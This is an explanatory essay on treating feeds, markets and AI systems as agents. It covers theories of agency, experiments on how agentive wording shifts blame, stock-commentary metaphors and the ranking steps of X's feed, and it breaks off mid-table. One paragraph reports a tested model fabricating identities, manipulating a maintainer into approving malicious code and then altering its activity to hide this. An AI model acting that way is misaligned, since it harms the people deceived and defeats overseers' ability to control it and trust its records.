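# Treating "the algorithm", "the market" and "the system" as agents when explaining AI

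## What it means to say that an abstraction acts

"The algorithm wants to keep you angry" is a common explanation of why a social media feed is full of quarrels. Here "the algorithm" stands for a large amount of software, the company that runs it, the rules its staff wrote and the habits of millions of users, and "wants" is a verb ordinarily used about people. People often explain technology and institutions this way, saying that "the market demands automation" or "the system rejected the claim". Some of these sentences explain a good deal, but others name an imaginary actor when the listener needed to hear about a decision, a price or a piece of code.

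Critics of social media talk this way, and so do the companies. The blogger hollymathnerd, comparing her feed with a friend's, asked what the algorithm "wants from us" and decided that hers "doesn't want me angry — not yet. It wants me aligned." YouTube, on its help page for people who make videos, announces that "the algorithm has two goals": helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and maximising their long-term satisfaction. A few lines further down, the company advises the same readers to stop asking whether the algorithm likes their work and to ask whether their audience does. Todd Beaupré, a director of product management at YouTube, gave that advice from the stage of the VidCon convention in 2022, as Tubefilter (2022) reported. His point was practical. Creators who picture a judge they must please look in the wrong place, if the ranking follows what viewers do. (YouTube also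 has an interest in creators thinking about viewers and not about YouTube.)

### Four readings of one sentence

A speaker may be using "the algorithm" as shorthand for a company, just as "the White House said" means that some official said it. Linguists call this metonymy, which a dictionary definition quoted by Radden and Koevecses (2007) describes as using the name of one thing for something else "with which it is associated". Read this way, "the algorithm wants users angry" means that managers or engineers at the platform want users angry. That is a strong claim, and the usual evidence for it falls short. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, Facebook's own researchers found that its ranking favoured posts that drew emoji reactions, especially the angry face, and that such posts tended to keep users engaged, which was the key to the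 business. Those findings show that the company wanted engagement and got anger along with it, but not that anyone there wanted the anger. Still, staff who keep such a ranking after learning what it does have chosen to accept its effects.

Someone who says that the feed wants you angry may mean it only as an aid to prediction: the feed behaves *as if* it wanted you angry, so you can expect another quarrel after this one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. His standard example is a chess program, whose next move is easier to forecast by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its code. The speaker makes no claim about what is inside the feed, but the forecast can still be wrong. A user who lingers only on bread-baking videos should start to see quarrels about bread if the feed behaves as if it wanted users angry, but more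 bread-baking videos if it behaves as if it wanted them to stay.

Someone may also mean literally that something in the platform's machines has a goal and uses information about you to pick posts that will achieve it. This is not absurd, but anyone who claims it has to identify the goal correctly. If a ranking program scores posts by how likely users are to react, its goal, if it has one, is to get reactions, and anger is a means to that goal or a by-product.

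The last possibility doesn't require anyone to want the result. Platforms earn money from attention, the ranking rewards posts that hold attention, hostile posts hold it well, and people who post learn what gets a response. Research described in Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, found that an engagement-based ranking, like the one most platforms use, amplified emotional and toxic content and made users perceive more political polarisation. When the researchers substituted a ranking that held back extreme users and gave a fairer sample of the whole conversation, divisive content fell and users enjoyed the platform more. So hostility depends partly on the ranking, not only on what people bring with them.

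It is hard to say how much the ranking algorithm matters. Stafford, in *The better algorithms of our nature*, points out that angry tweets may get many retweets because people prefer to share anger, or because the ranking shows them more of it, since people can only share what they have seen. He guesses that the ranking compounds an existing bias. An explanation based on incentives can include both causes, which is a large part of its appeal.

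A sentence such as "the algorithm wants users angry" can be true on one reading and false on another. Suppose a platform's engineers spend a year trying to make the feed calmer, and management drops each change because it reduces revenue. Nobody there wants angry users, so the sentence is false as shorthand for what people at the company want. It may still be a good enough forecast of what the feed will show, and it is correct as a claim about the company's incentives. Replying that software can't want anything refutes only the literal claim, which the speaker may never have believed.

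### Agents, abstractions and personification

From here on, an *agent* is something whose behaviour is well explained by goals it pursues and information it responds to. A dog that hears a tin opening and runs to the kitchen is an agent. An agent in this sense need not be conscious or morally responsible. The philosopher Christian List (2025) gives a similar definition in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where an intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List uses "belief" to mean only a representation of how things are, and "desire" to mean only a representation of how they are to be, or a ranking of such states.

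Different fields use "agency" differently, and much of the disagreement over AI comes from that. In the broadest sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that causes a change acts, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for intentional action, which on the standard theory is behaviour that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. A rival account, based on biology, defines "minimal agency" as the ability of a thing to regulate its own interactions with its surroundings and maintain itself through metabolism. On this account, a bacterium is an agent even without mental states, but artificial systems are not agents.

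Computer scientists have defined "agent" broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) says that AI probably borrowed the word from physics and biology. More recent definitions are stricter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and adopts a definition that requires increasingly complex and consequential goal-directed action, across several domains, with limited outside control.

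Sociologists disagree about what counts as an actor. Bruno Latour included anything that makes a difference to what happens, even a hammer or a basket. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think this definition obscures power and accountability. They also reject computer scientists' habit of treating agency as a property that models have to varying degrees. In their view, agency is something people ascribe to one another, and the word has no meaning apart from the practice of holding someone to account.

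Different fields may need different concepts of agency, as *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sensibly argues, so there may be no need to choose one. Problems arise when someone uses the word in one field's sense but draws a conclusion that depends on another's. "Agentic AI" is a technical term for software that pursues goals with some autonomy, but agency means something rather different in ethics, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns. Calling a product "agentic" therefore doesn't establish anything about its moral standing.

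A *named abstraction* is a noun that stands for many people, rules and machines together. In "the market fell on Tuesday", for example, "the market" covers thousands of separate trades. *Personification* is describing something that is not a person as if it had intentions, wishes or feelings. An office worker who mutters that the printer hates her is personifying it, even though she knows it doesn't. *Anthropomorphism* is believing or assuming that something non-human has human mental traits, as when an owner thinks his robot vacuum cleaner gets lonely. (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, for any attribution of human-like properties.) Either can occur without the other. A user can describe a chatbot in purely technical terms and still assume that it cares about her.

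*Reification* is a long-standing term in social theory for treating an abstraction or a social relation as if it were a concrete thing with powers of its own. A tenant who blames a higher rent on the housing market, and thinks of the market as a kind of weather, has reified it. A landlord set the rent after looking at what other landlords charge. Such talk may still express something true about the speaker's position. An essay in The Yale Review concedes that the picture of technology as a force that remakes culture by itself is poor media theory, but argues that it captures users' feeling that something like a force of nature changed the terms and gave them no say.

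### Three questions that run together

Calling something an agent raises three separate questions: whether it is one, whether calling it one helps anyone explain or predict what it does, and who is responsible for what happens.

Dennett comes close to equating being an agent with being usefully described as one. He defines an intentional system as anything that people can "usefully and voluminously" predict by treating it as a believer with goals. For List, the success of such descriptions is evidence that something is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence is good evidence that its holder can drive but doesn't give them the ability. The evidence counts for little where a plainer description works as well. Describing a thermostat's switch accounts for the same behaviour as saying that the device "believes" the room is too cold and "desires" twenty degrees, and List sees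 no need to credit it with choices. Something can also be an agent when treating it as one doesn't help to predict what it will do. A man falling off a ladder is an agent, but his wishes don't help to predict his path.

Moral responsibility requires more than agency. List suggests that great apes plausibly choose and control what they do, but that non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. People can judge a model's answer correct or indecent without supposing that the model is responsible for it. A person can also be responsible for what another agent does, as an owner is for a dog that bites.

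The 2026 paper *AI Narrative Breakdown* combines several questions by taking agency to imply an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. It concludes that AI systems have no meaningful agency, and that describing them as acting diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. This concern is serious, but it doesn't depend on denying that AI systems are agents. An employer is responsible for much of what an employee does at work, though nobody doubts that the employee is an agent. A company could be responsible for its software on similar terms, whether or not the software is an agent.

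### The algorithm, the program and the AI agent

"The algorithm" in the sentence about anger is an abstraction for the particular software, on particular servers, that ranked particular posts for one user this morning. On any large platform, that software is a whole suite of algorithms, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes. By contrast, an AI system designed to pursue tasks by itself takes an objective from a user, plans the steps, writes and runs code or calls on other programs, checks the results and adjusts its plan. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes such systems, which pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention, from older classifiers that carry out one strictly defined task.

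The AI systems of 2026 plan and carry out long tasks. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a case disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models. During a cyber-security test, Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, researched the human maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats the episode as anecdotal evidence that such systems adopt intermediate goals that nobody programmed. Even as an anecdote, it is hard to reconcile with the view that software never acts. The goal of the test connects the steps, and it is hard to explain the fake identities without mentioning that goal.

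*AI Narrative Breakdown* objects that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers add deliberately. But a courier still acts when somebody else sets the destination, and List argues that even if a system's circuits are deterministic, the best account of its behaviour can describe it as choosing among options. Another objection is that many systems do nothing until someone prompts them, and List answers that their agency may be dormant between prompts, like a hibernating animal's. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence of real intentions in these systems and propose a more guarded label, "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and limits still come from human design and use. Such a tool has agency in the thin sense defined above, but this doesn't settle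 who is responsible for what it does. Fourie observes that when Anthropic and OpenAI reported unauthorised actions by their own systems, nobody ascribed those actions to a particular agent, whether the company or the developers who had set up the tests.

Neither the slogan that software never acts nor the existence of AI agents can settle whether "the algorithm wants to keep you angry" is a useful explanation. Explaining a program that ranks posts by predicted clicks may require no more talk of goals than explaining a thermostat does, even if the same company also runs a planning system.

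## How wording makes an abstraction look like an agent

Most people who say that the algorithm wants them angry are using a familiar sentence pattern, and few have first concluded that the algorithm is an agent. The pattern implies causes and wishes that they may not have intended. Psychologists have tested how far listeners act on these implications, and the effects are well established for sentences about people but less consistent for sentences about markets and AI.

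### From a process to a doer

Suppose a benefits office uses software to check applications. A manager sets a minimum score, a clerk types in an applicant's details, the program calculates a score below the minimum, and the office sends a refusal letter. This account mentions the people involved, so a listener can ask why the manager chose that minimum. An official report may shorten it all to "the automated assessment". Linguists call this nominalisation, which means making a noun out of something that happens. It saves writers from repeating the whole procedure in every paragraph, but readers are less likely to ask who did the assessing when they see the noun "assessment" instead of the verb "assess".

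The new noun can then become the subject of a sentence. This is harmless enough in "The assessment took place on Tuesday", but it becomes a problem when the verb usually describes something people do, as in "the assessment rejected her claim". That wording gives the applicant something other than the manager to be angry with.

Linguists have long argued that the subject of a transitive verb (one with a direct object) tends to sound like something that causes the event, is aware of it and means it to happen. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary product called Scan AI. A writer can report that doctors saved lives by using Scan AI to spot early cancers, or that Scan AI saved lives by enabling doctors to spot them. Both reports describe the same events, but the second presents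 the software as saving lives and the doctors as assisting. The technical name for giving a thing the grammatical role of a doer is "grammatical metaphor".

Listeners tend to take the subject of a sentence as an agent, but they often override this tendency when they know what the subject is. People who hear "the key opened the door" or "the storm tore off the roof" don't conclude that the key or the storm intended anything. The subject position mainly suggests what made the difference, while verbs such as "tried", "refused" and "knew" also suggest a mind. Most people understand "the algorithm" less well than they understand a key, so they are less able to correct the impression that a sentence about it leaves.

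In an experiment, researchers can change only the subject of a sentence, add verbs such as "tried" and "knew", or tell readers outright that a machine has a mind. Each of these tests something different, but researchers often discuss all three together as the effects of agentive or anthropomorphic language.

### The toppled candle

The clearest test of grammar's effect used a story about a person rather than a machine. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a restaurant fire. Mrs. Smith gets up from dinner, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and then the carpet. Half the students read that she "toppled the candle", and the other half read that "the candle toppled". The two versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

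Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 versus 4.01 on a seven-point scale). They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 in damage, an average of $935 versus $689 in the other group. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which is large for such a small change in wording.

Agentive wording could reasonably count as evidence, since someone who chooses to write "she toppled the candle" may have seen her knock it over. To separate blame from punishment, Fausey and Boroditsky told another 179 students how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs. Smith. The agentive version still raised the amount students said she should pay, from $578 to $731. The researchers then used an event that readers could see for themselves, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume on live television. Nearly all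 of the 589 participants had heard of it, and about two thirds watched the video as part of the study. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, against 30% among those who read that "part of the bodice tore". The gap was much the same whether or not they watched the video, which is hard to explain if readers were only using the words to work out what had happened.

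Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, published their plan in advance and replicated the results of the candle experiments with a large sample of American English speakers. A poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the Napkin Ignited'*, also reports the effect among American undergraduates. The effect is much weaker in Croatian, so results from English can't be assumed to hold for language in general. Tonković and colleagues found that wording had a smaller effect on blame in Croatian and none on the fine. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, extended the Croatian work to other accidents and found that wording changed blame in only some of the stories and never changed the penalty. Part of the reason may be that speakers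 of different languages differ in how routinely they name a doer when they describe an accident.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether wording influences blame or reflects it. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913 and found guilty verdicts in 77% of cases containing "burned it" but 57% of those containing "it burned". As they point out, witnesses may have used agentive wording about defendants who were in fact guilty. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found similar associations in more than 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the author behaved badly, and the same doubt applies. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* provides direct evidence that belief also shapes wording. In one experiment, people who watched someone cause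 damage were more likely to describe it with transitive verbs if they thought the person had meant it. A creator who complains that the algorithm buried her video has probably already decided where the fault lies, and her followers then hear that judgment in her wording.

The candle experiments show that readers hold a possible culprit more responsible when the grammar makes her the doer. But Mrs. Smith is a person, so the experiments don't show that grammar can make readers treat something without a mind as a culprit. That would depend on readers being willing to see purposes in things, and the evidence on this goes back to a cartoon from the 1940s.

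### Purposes in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a box with a flap that opened and closed. When asked to describe what had happened, nearly everyone told a story about characters, such as one in which the large triangle was a bully and the other two shapes were running away from him. The film had no faces or commentary, so the movement alone was enough to make viewers see characters.

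Upward movement suggests life more strongly than downward movement does. Stones roll downhill and leaves drift down, but usually only living things climb a slope steadily. Even infants seem to treat a shape that rises over an obstacle as acting on purpose. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) draws on this research to argue that people have two ready-made ways of understanding movement, one for living things that move themselves and one for objects pushed by outside forces. People tend to understand a rising path in the first way and a falling path in the second.

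People also see minds in things that don't move, so movement can't be the only cause. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that make this more likely. The first is that people know more about being human than about being anything else, so human motives come to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. This habit weakens as they learn how the thing works. The second is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which is strongest when something behaves erratically. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see a pet or a gadget as a companion.

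The first two factors fit "the algorithm" fairly well. Few users know how a feed ranks posts, the results change from day to day, and some users depend on them for an income. Users therefore have good reason to want a theory of its goals. If the account is right, people who understand a system should be less inclined to personify it and less influenced by someone else's wording. Researchers can test this.

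Seeing a mind in something doesn't always lead to blaming it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 48 people in Japan played a simple money game against a woman, a small robot that nodded and greeted them, and a computer with a webcam. All three opponents chose their moves at random, and the players always earned less than they had expected. On average, the players blamed the three about equally. But those who thought the robot could feel held it more responsible for the poor result, while those who thought it could plan were less likely to see it as the cause, perhaps because they assumed that a clever robot wouldn't play badly. Neither pattern appeared for the computer, which had almost no body, and the things people call "the algorithm" and "the market" have even less of one.

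### "The Dow fought its way upward"

A price chart gives the stock market a visible shape, a line that climbs, dips and recovers much as Heider and Simmel's triangles moved around their box. Television commentators describe that movement every evening. Morris and colleagues studied what makes commentators choose particular words and how those words affect an audience.

A study of stock market commentary divided the commentators' metaphors into two kinds. Agent metaphors describe a price change as something the market does of its own will, as in "the Dow fought its way upward". Object metaphors describe it as something that happens to an inanimate object, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". The study covered only market indices, which average the share prices of many companies. A commentator who says that Apple picked up its pace might mean Apple's staff, but one who says the same of the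 Nasdaq is not describing a joint effort by the employees of several thousand companies.

In the first experiment, Cornell undergraduates looked at six days of trading on the Nasdaq, three rising and three falling. Each day came with a commentator's remark that used an agent metaphor, an object metaphor or no metaphor. Some students saw each day's prices in a chart and others saw them in a table. They then predicted where the index would close the next day on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning the same level. They also guessed what the commentator expected and what his listeners would expect.

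Among students who saw charts, agent metaphors widened the gap between forecasts made after rising days and those made after falling days. With these metaphors, the average forecast rating was 4.73 after a rising day and 3.22 after a falling day, a gap of 1.51 points. The gap was 0.55 with object metaphors and 0.42 with plain descriptions, both small enough to be due to chance. So readers who were told that the Nasdaq had "climbed" expected it to keep rising, and readers who were given a description of a fall as deliberate expected it to keep falling.

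This expectation is a mistake if daily prices follow a random walk, as Morris and colleagues take them to do. In a random walk, tomorrow's price is today's price plus a step that earlier steps do nothing to predict:

*P*(tomorrow) = *P*(today) + *e*,

where the average value of *e* is the same whatever happened today. Coin tosses work like this, and five heads in a row tell you nothing about the sixth toss. The usual argument for applying the model to shares is that traders act on news at once. If today's rise were a reliable sign of another tomorrow, people would buy today, and the price would already have gone up. Share prices do drift upwards over the years, so a careful forecaster might put tomorrow's close slightly above today's. But she would do so after a bad day as well as a good one. The gap between her forecasts after rising and falling days should therefore be zero, with or without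 the drift, and 1.51 is a long way from zero. Real markets do depart from a random walk in places, with some studies finding overreaction and others the reverse. A commentator's choice of verb is still no guide to which is coming.

Wording had a small effect on readers' own forecasts, accounting for about 4% of the variation left after the analysis allowed for other factors. Its effect on what readers thought the commentator expected was about three times as large, at 13%. When the researchers controlled for what readers thought the commentator expected, the effect on readers' own forecasts disappeared. This suggests that the students took "climbed" as a sign that the commentator was optimistic and followed his lead, which they could do without picturing the Nasdaq as a climber.

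Morris and colleagues reject the explanation that readers were only picking up the commentator's opinion, because the metaphors worked with charts and not with tables, though the words were identical. The results are mixed. The difference between charts and tables was statistically reliable for what listeners would expect, just short of reliable for what the commentator expected, and not reliable for the students' own forecasts. The paper also reports 64 participants, but its statistics imply about 108. So there is fair evidence that agent metaphors strengthen the expectation of a trend, and weaker evidence that they do so by making readers think of the market as alive.

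The evidence on what prompts agent metaphors is stronger. Morris and colleagues collected every description of the three main American stock indices on CNBC's evening programme *Business Center* from January to June 2000. Of 1,454 descriptions, 569 were agent metaphors, 433 were object metaphors and 452 were neither. The more an index had gained, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). The link between price direction and metaphor was stronger on days when prices moved steadily than when they fluctuated.

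Those months followed a long boom, and commentators may have described rises as purposeful because they still expected them. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise on 774 descriptions from the following winter, after a slump, and found that commentators again used agent metaphors for rises. "Jumped" and "climbed" were the most common verbs for a steady rise. For a steady fall, "fell" made up 31% of descriptions, followed by "tumbled" at 16%. This time the effect of steadiness was clear only for object metaphors.

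A laboratory study then tested another suspicion, that commentators describe the market as having a will when it does what they hope. Seventy Stanford students described charts aloud as if telling friends about the day. Some thought the charts showed the Nasdaq, which was a good sign for local jobs when it rose. Others thought they showed an index of energy prices, which had brought blackouts to California. Judges who hadn't seen the charts rated how far each description made the market the source of its own movement. Descriptions of rises scored 2.71 on average and descriptions of falls 1.49, and the gap appeared whether or not a rise was good news. The gap is very large by the standards of the field, and it was again larger for steady trends. Vocabulary may contribute to it as well as perception, because English speakers may have more lively verbs for going up than for going down.

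The studies suggest that audiences hear rises described as the market's own doing and falls described as accidents, and so expect rises to last longer than they will. Morris and colleagues speculate that the growth of financial television may have helped to inflate share prices in the late 1990s, but their studies measured forecasts on a questionnaire, and nobody in them bought or sold anything.

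Personifying the market doesn't always mislead people, and the best counterexample comes from the same paper. In *The Intelligent Investor*, Benjamin Graham asks readers to imagine a moody salesman, Mr. Market, who comes to the door every day offering to trade shares in a company, sometimes for far more than they are worth and sometimes for far less. Graham advises readers to work out the company's value for themselves and deal with Mr. Market only when his price is foolish. Mr. Market is much more of a person than a Dow described as fighting its way upward, yet he teaches almost the opposite lesson, that yesterday's price is a poor guide to tomorrow's. The idea that the market has a steady purpose is what misleads investors, and a fickle Mr. Market doesn't encourage that idea. This is true whether or not a market could count as an agent in some stricter sense.

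### Dr. A.I., a portrait and Tony

Three studies varied how a text described an AI system and then asked readers who was responsible for what happened. The changes differed considerably between studies, and the study whose wording was closest to ordinary usage found the least effect. The three are still often cited together as proof that describing AI as an agent takes the blame off people.

Petersen and Almor wrote two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot made by the company Health A.I. The program recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", then "made an error". In the instrument version, the company created the program to give advice based on the company's data, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" the program. The versions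 differ in grammar, and only the agent version uses mental verbs and the word "error".

After excluding people who hadn't finished or couldn't recall the story, the researchers had 122 students at the University of South Carolina. On a scale up to 100, the AI's average responsibility was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, so the wording made no visible difference. The company's average was slightly higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3), the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

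They argue, reasonably, that averages are a poor guide here because many students answered 0, 50 or 100. They instead used a statistical model suited to such clustered data, and included each student's self-rated experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when they had read the agent version, and students with more experience didn't (p = 0.032). This matches the prediction from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory that people who know how a thing works are less easily led to think it has a mind.

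The result for the company is harder to explain. Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording led all their participants to hold the company less responsible, and that the effect was stronger among the more experienced. They suggest that experienced readers refused to blame a program but still came away thinking the company had done less. That may be right, but they had predicted that experience would weaken the effect of wording. Their statistical model also doesn't support the claim about all participants. Because the model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its figure for wording alone describes only readers at one level of experience. In the raw averages, participants who read the agentive wording held the company more responsible. "More experienced" is also relative, since the median student rated their experience at 10 out of 100, and students gave these ratings only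 after reading the story.

Petersen and Almor mention earlier research with a similar pattern. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than when they read that the "UR-5" was in idle mode. The same research team did not find the effect among technology students. The students may have known too much about robots to be influenced by the wording, or the first result may have been a fluke. The two studies used somewhat different methods, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

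Wording made a clearer difference in a study of art. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an image-generating program, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. A Parisian collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using lightly altered code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, but Christie's announced that it was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious kept the money and Barrat got none. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used a story based on the case that described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself.

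Readers of the second description gave the AI more responsibility and the human artist less. The shifts were modest, roughly 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation, going by the test statistics. When readers divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, the artist's share fell by 0.6 of a standard deviation. But the technologist, who had created the learning algorithm, got more of both responsibility and money. This counts against the view that personifying a machine simply relieves humans of responsibility. Part of the artist's credit went to another person, possibly because readers thought of the technologist as the maker or teacher of a new artist, the AI. Under either description, readers still held the human artist more accountable than anyone else.

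The study can't show that the wording alone caused this effect. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in the agent story also *behaves* more independently than the AI in the tool story. Readers may have given the artist less credit because the artist did less in that story.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, went furthest in describing an AI as having a mind. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video company whose AI shows violent clips to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was called Tony, who "can make intentional decisions" and is "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". The others read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government. They assigned 10.2% to Tony and 5.8% to the nameless AI. The company's share was 23.2% when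 the AI was called Tony and 29.5% when it had no name.

These differences are striking, but the evidence for them is weak. Both only just reached significance on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have passed the more usual two-tailed test. The shares also had to add up to 100, so any increase in Tony's share had to reduce someone else's. In another of Joo's experiments, participants rated each party separately. The human-like AI, described as a tall dog-owner called Tay, again got more blame than the plain one (3.03 against 2.36 out of 7), but the company got no less blame, and if anything slightly more. It is quite possible that people who come to blame the AI assign more blame in total, and that the company appears to benefit only when a questionnaire fixes the total.

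The candle result deserves the most confidence in this literature. The effect is moderate in size, a preregistered study has reproduced it in English, and the two texts differ only in grammar. However, it concerns a human being. For AI, the most consistent finding is that readers assign the system more responsibility when a text presents it as a character with a mind or as working on its own. There is little evidence that ordinary agentive wording does the same. Petersen and Almor found little difference between group averages, but earlier experiments found that readers held radon gas or obesity more responsible when it was the grammatical doer. Petersen and Almor's comparison may therefore have been too weak, since both groups read about a program called "Dr. A.I.", a name that already presented it as a physician.

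The studies don't yet establish that wording lowers the share of the blame given to the company behind the AI. Petersen and Almor found a drop in their model but not in their averages, and Joo found one in only one of two experiments.

### How often the news makes AI the doer

Tony the guitarist is an extreme case, and newspapers rarely go that far. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) examined 18,032 English-language articles about AI published by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about large language models. The researchers used software to find 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject, then judged by hand whether each sentence presented the model as acting and whether it attributed a mind to it.

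Sentences that present the model as acting appeared in 742 of the 1,631 articles (45.5%). Sentences that credit a model with thinking, knowing or understanding appeared in 144 (8.8%), and Nguyen and Wischnewski found none that gave a model feelings. The *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used mental language disproportionately often. An outlet's region made no detectable difference, which suggests that house style matters more than national culture. Journalists seldom challenged such language explicitly. Only about 6% of the sentences with a model as their subject denied that it could do or think something.

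Mental language isn't always flattering. Some articles repeated companies' claims about their own products, others used "understands" as routine shorthand, and others were hostile. A journalist who calls chatbots "bullshitters", for example, personifies them to warn readers off.

The Tech Policy Press essay *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* objects even to mild, common sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students". Like *AI Narrative Breakdown*, it argues that such wording hides the people behind the system. Experiments don't fully support the idea that this changes what readers believe, and the evidence is weakest for mild wording like this. But the wording does leave people out. "ChatGPT wrote the essay", for example, doesn't mention the student who typed the request and handed in the result. That omission hardly matters in an article about what the software can do, but an article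 about cheating needs to mention the student.

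## What "the algorithm" refers to

"The algorithm" refers to different things depending on who is speaking, whereas a reader who sees "ChatGPT wrote the essay" at least knows which product is meant.

In computer science, an algorithm is a list of exact steps that turns an input into an output and then stops. Bubble sort, for example, puts a list in order by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbouring items that are the wrong way round, until a pass needs no swaps. Dourish, in *Algorithms and their others*, starts from Niklaus Wirth's 1975 formula that algorithms plus data structures equal programs. An algorithm in this sense is one part of a program, and a social media feed depends on many programs. But a user who complains about "the algorithm" means roughly whatever determines what appears on her screen. *Keyword* (2016) points out that software engineers often use the word for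 quite simple things, while the broader public uses it for something too complex to grasp.

Engineers don't always use the textbook meaning either. According to Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn't make any sense*, they rarely use "algorithm" for a specific procedure such as bubble sort, and sometimes use it for puzzling behaviour of the code as a whole. Companies also use the public meaning in their products. In *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Meta invites Facebook users to talk to "your algorithm" by typing what they want to see more or less of. The same announcement refers to the algorithms that rank and recommend posts, and the plural is closer to how the feed works.

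### What happens when a feed loads

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large feed to examine because the company has published much of its code. Its January 2026 release left out the numbers that show how much each kind of reaction counts, and heise online complained about the omission in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), X added them on 13 August.

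When someone opens the "For You" feed, one program fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches strangers' posts for ones that resemble what the user has responded to before. Together they produce a few thousand candidates, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

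Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to like, reply to, report or otherwise react to each remaining post. X's description of the system (2026) lists fifteen such reactions, and the August code contains more. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and its main input is the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The estimates for one post don't depend on which other posts are being considered.

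Another piece of software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. An author's second post then keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software may also raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. It then selects fifty posts, drops any that fail a last check for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows thirty-five. That check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so an author's followers may still see a post that no longer appears in anyone else's feed.

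In the last step, the software inserts ads and can move ordinary posts so that each ad appears next to material the advertiser would accept. The order on the screen therefore differs slightly from the ranking, and advertisers affect where posts they didn't pay for appear. Users supply most of the other inputs. They write the posts, and the model learned to predict reactions from their earlier reactions.

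Facebook's feed is structured similarly. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, the software collects every post a user could see, then uses thousands of "signals", such as past likes and comments, to predict which posts the user will find most interesting.

### Two posts and three reactions

The central calculation is short enough to do by hand. For each post,

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability).

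Suppose two posts are candidates for a user's X feed, a quarrel about parking and a video of someone baking bread. In August 2026, X's actual weights were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for tapping "not interested". The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out every other reaction.

| Reaction | Weight | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: points | Bread: probability | Bread: points |
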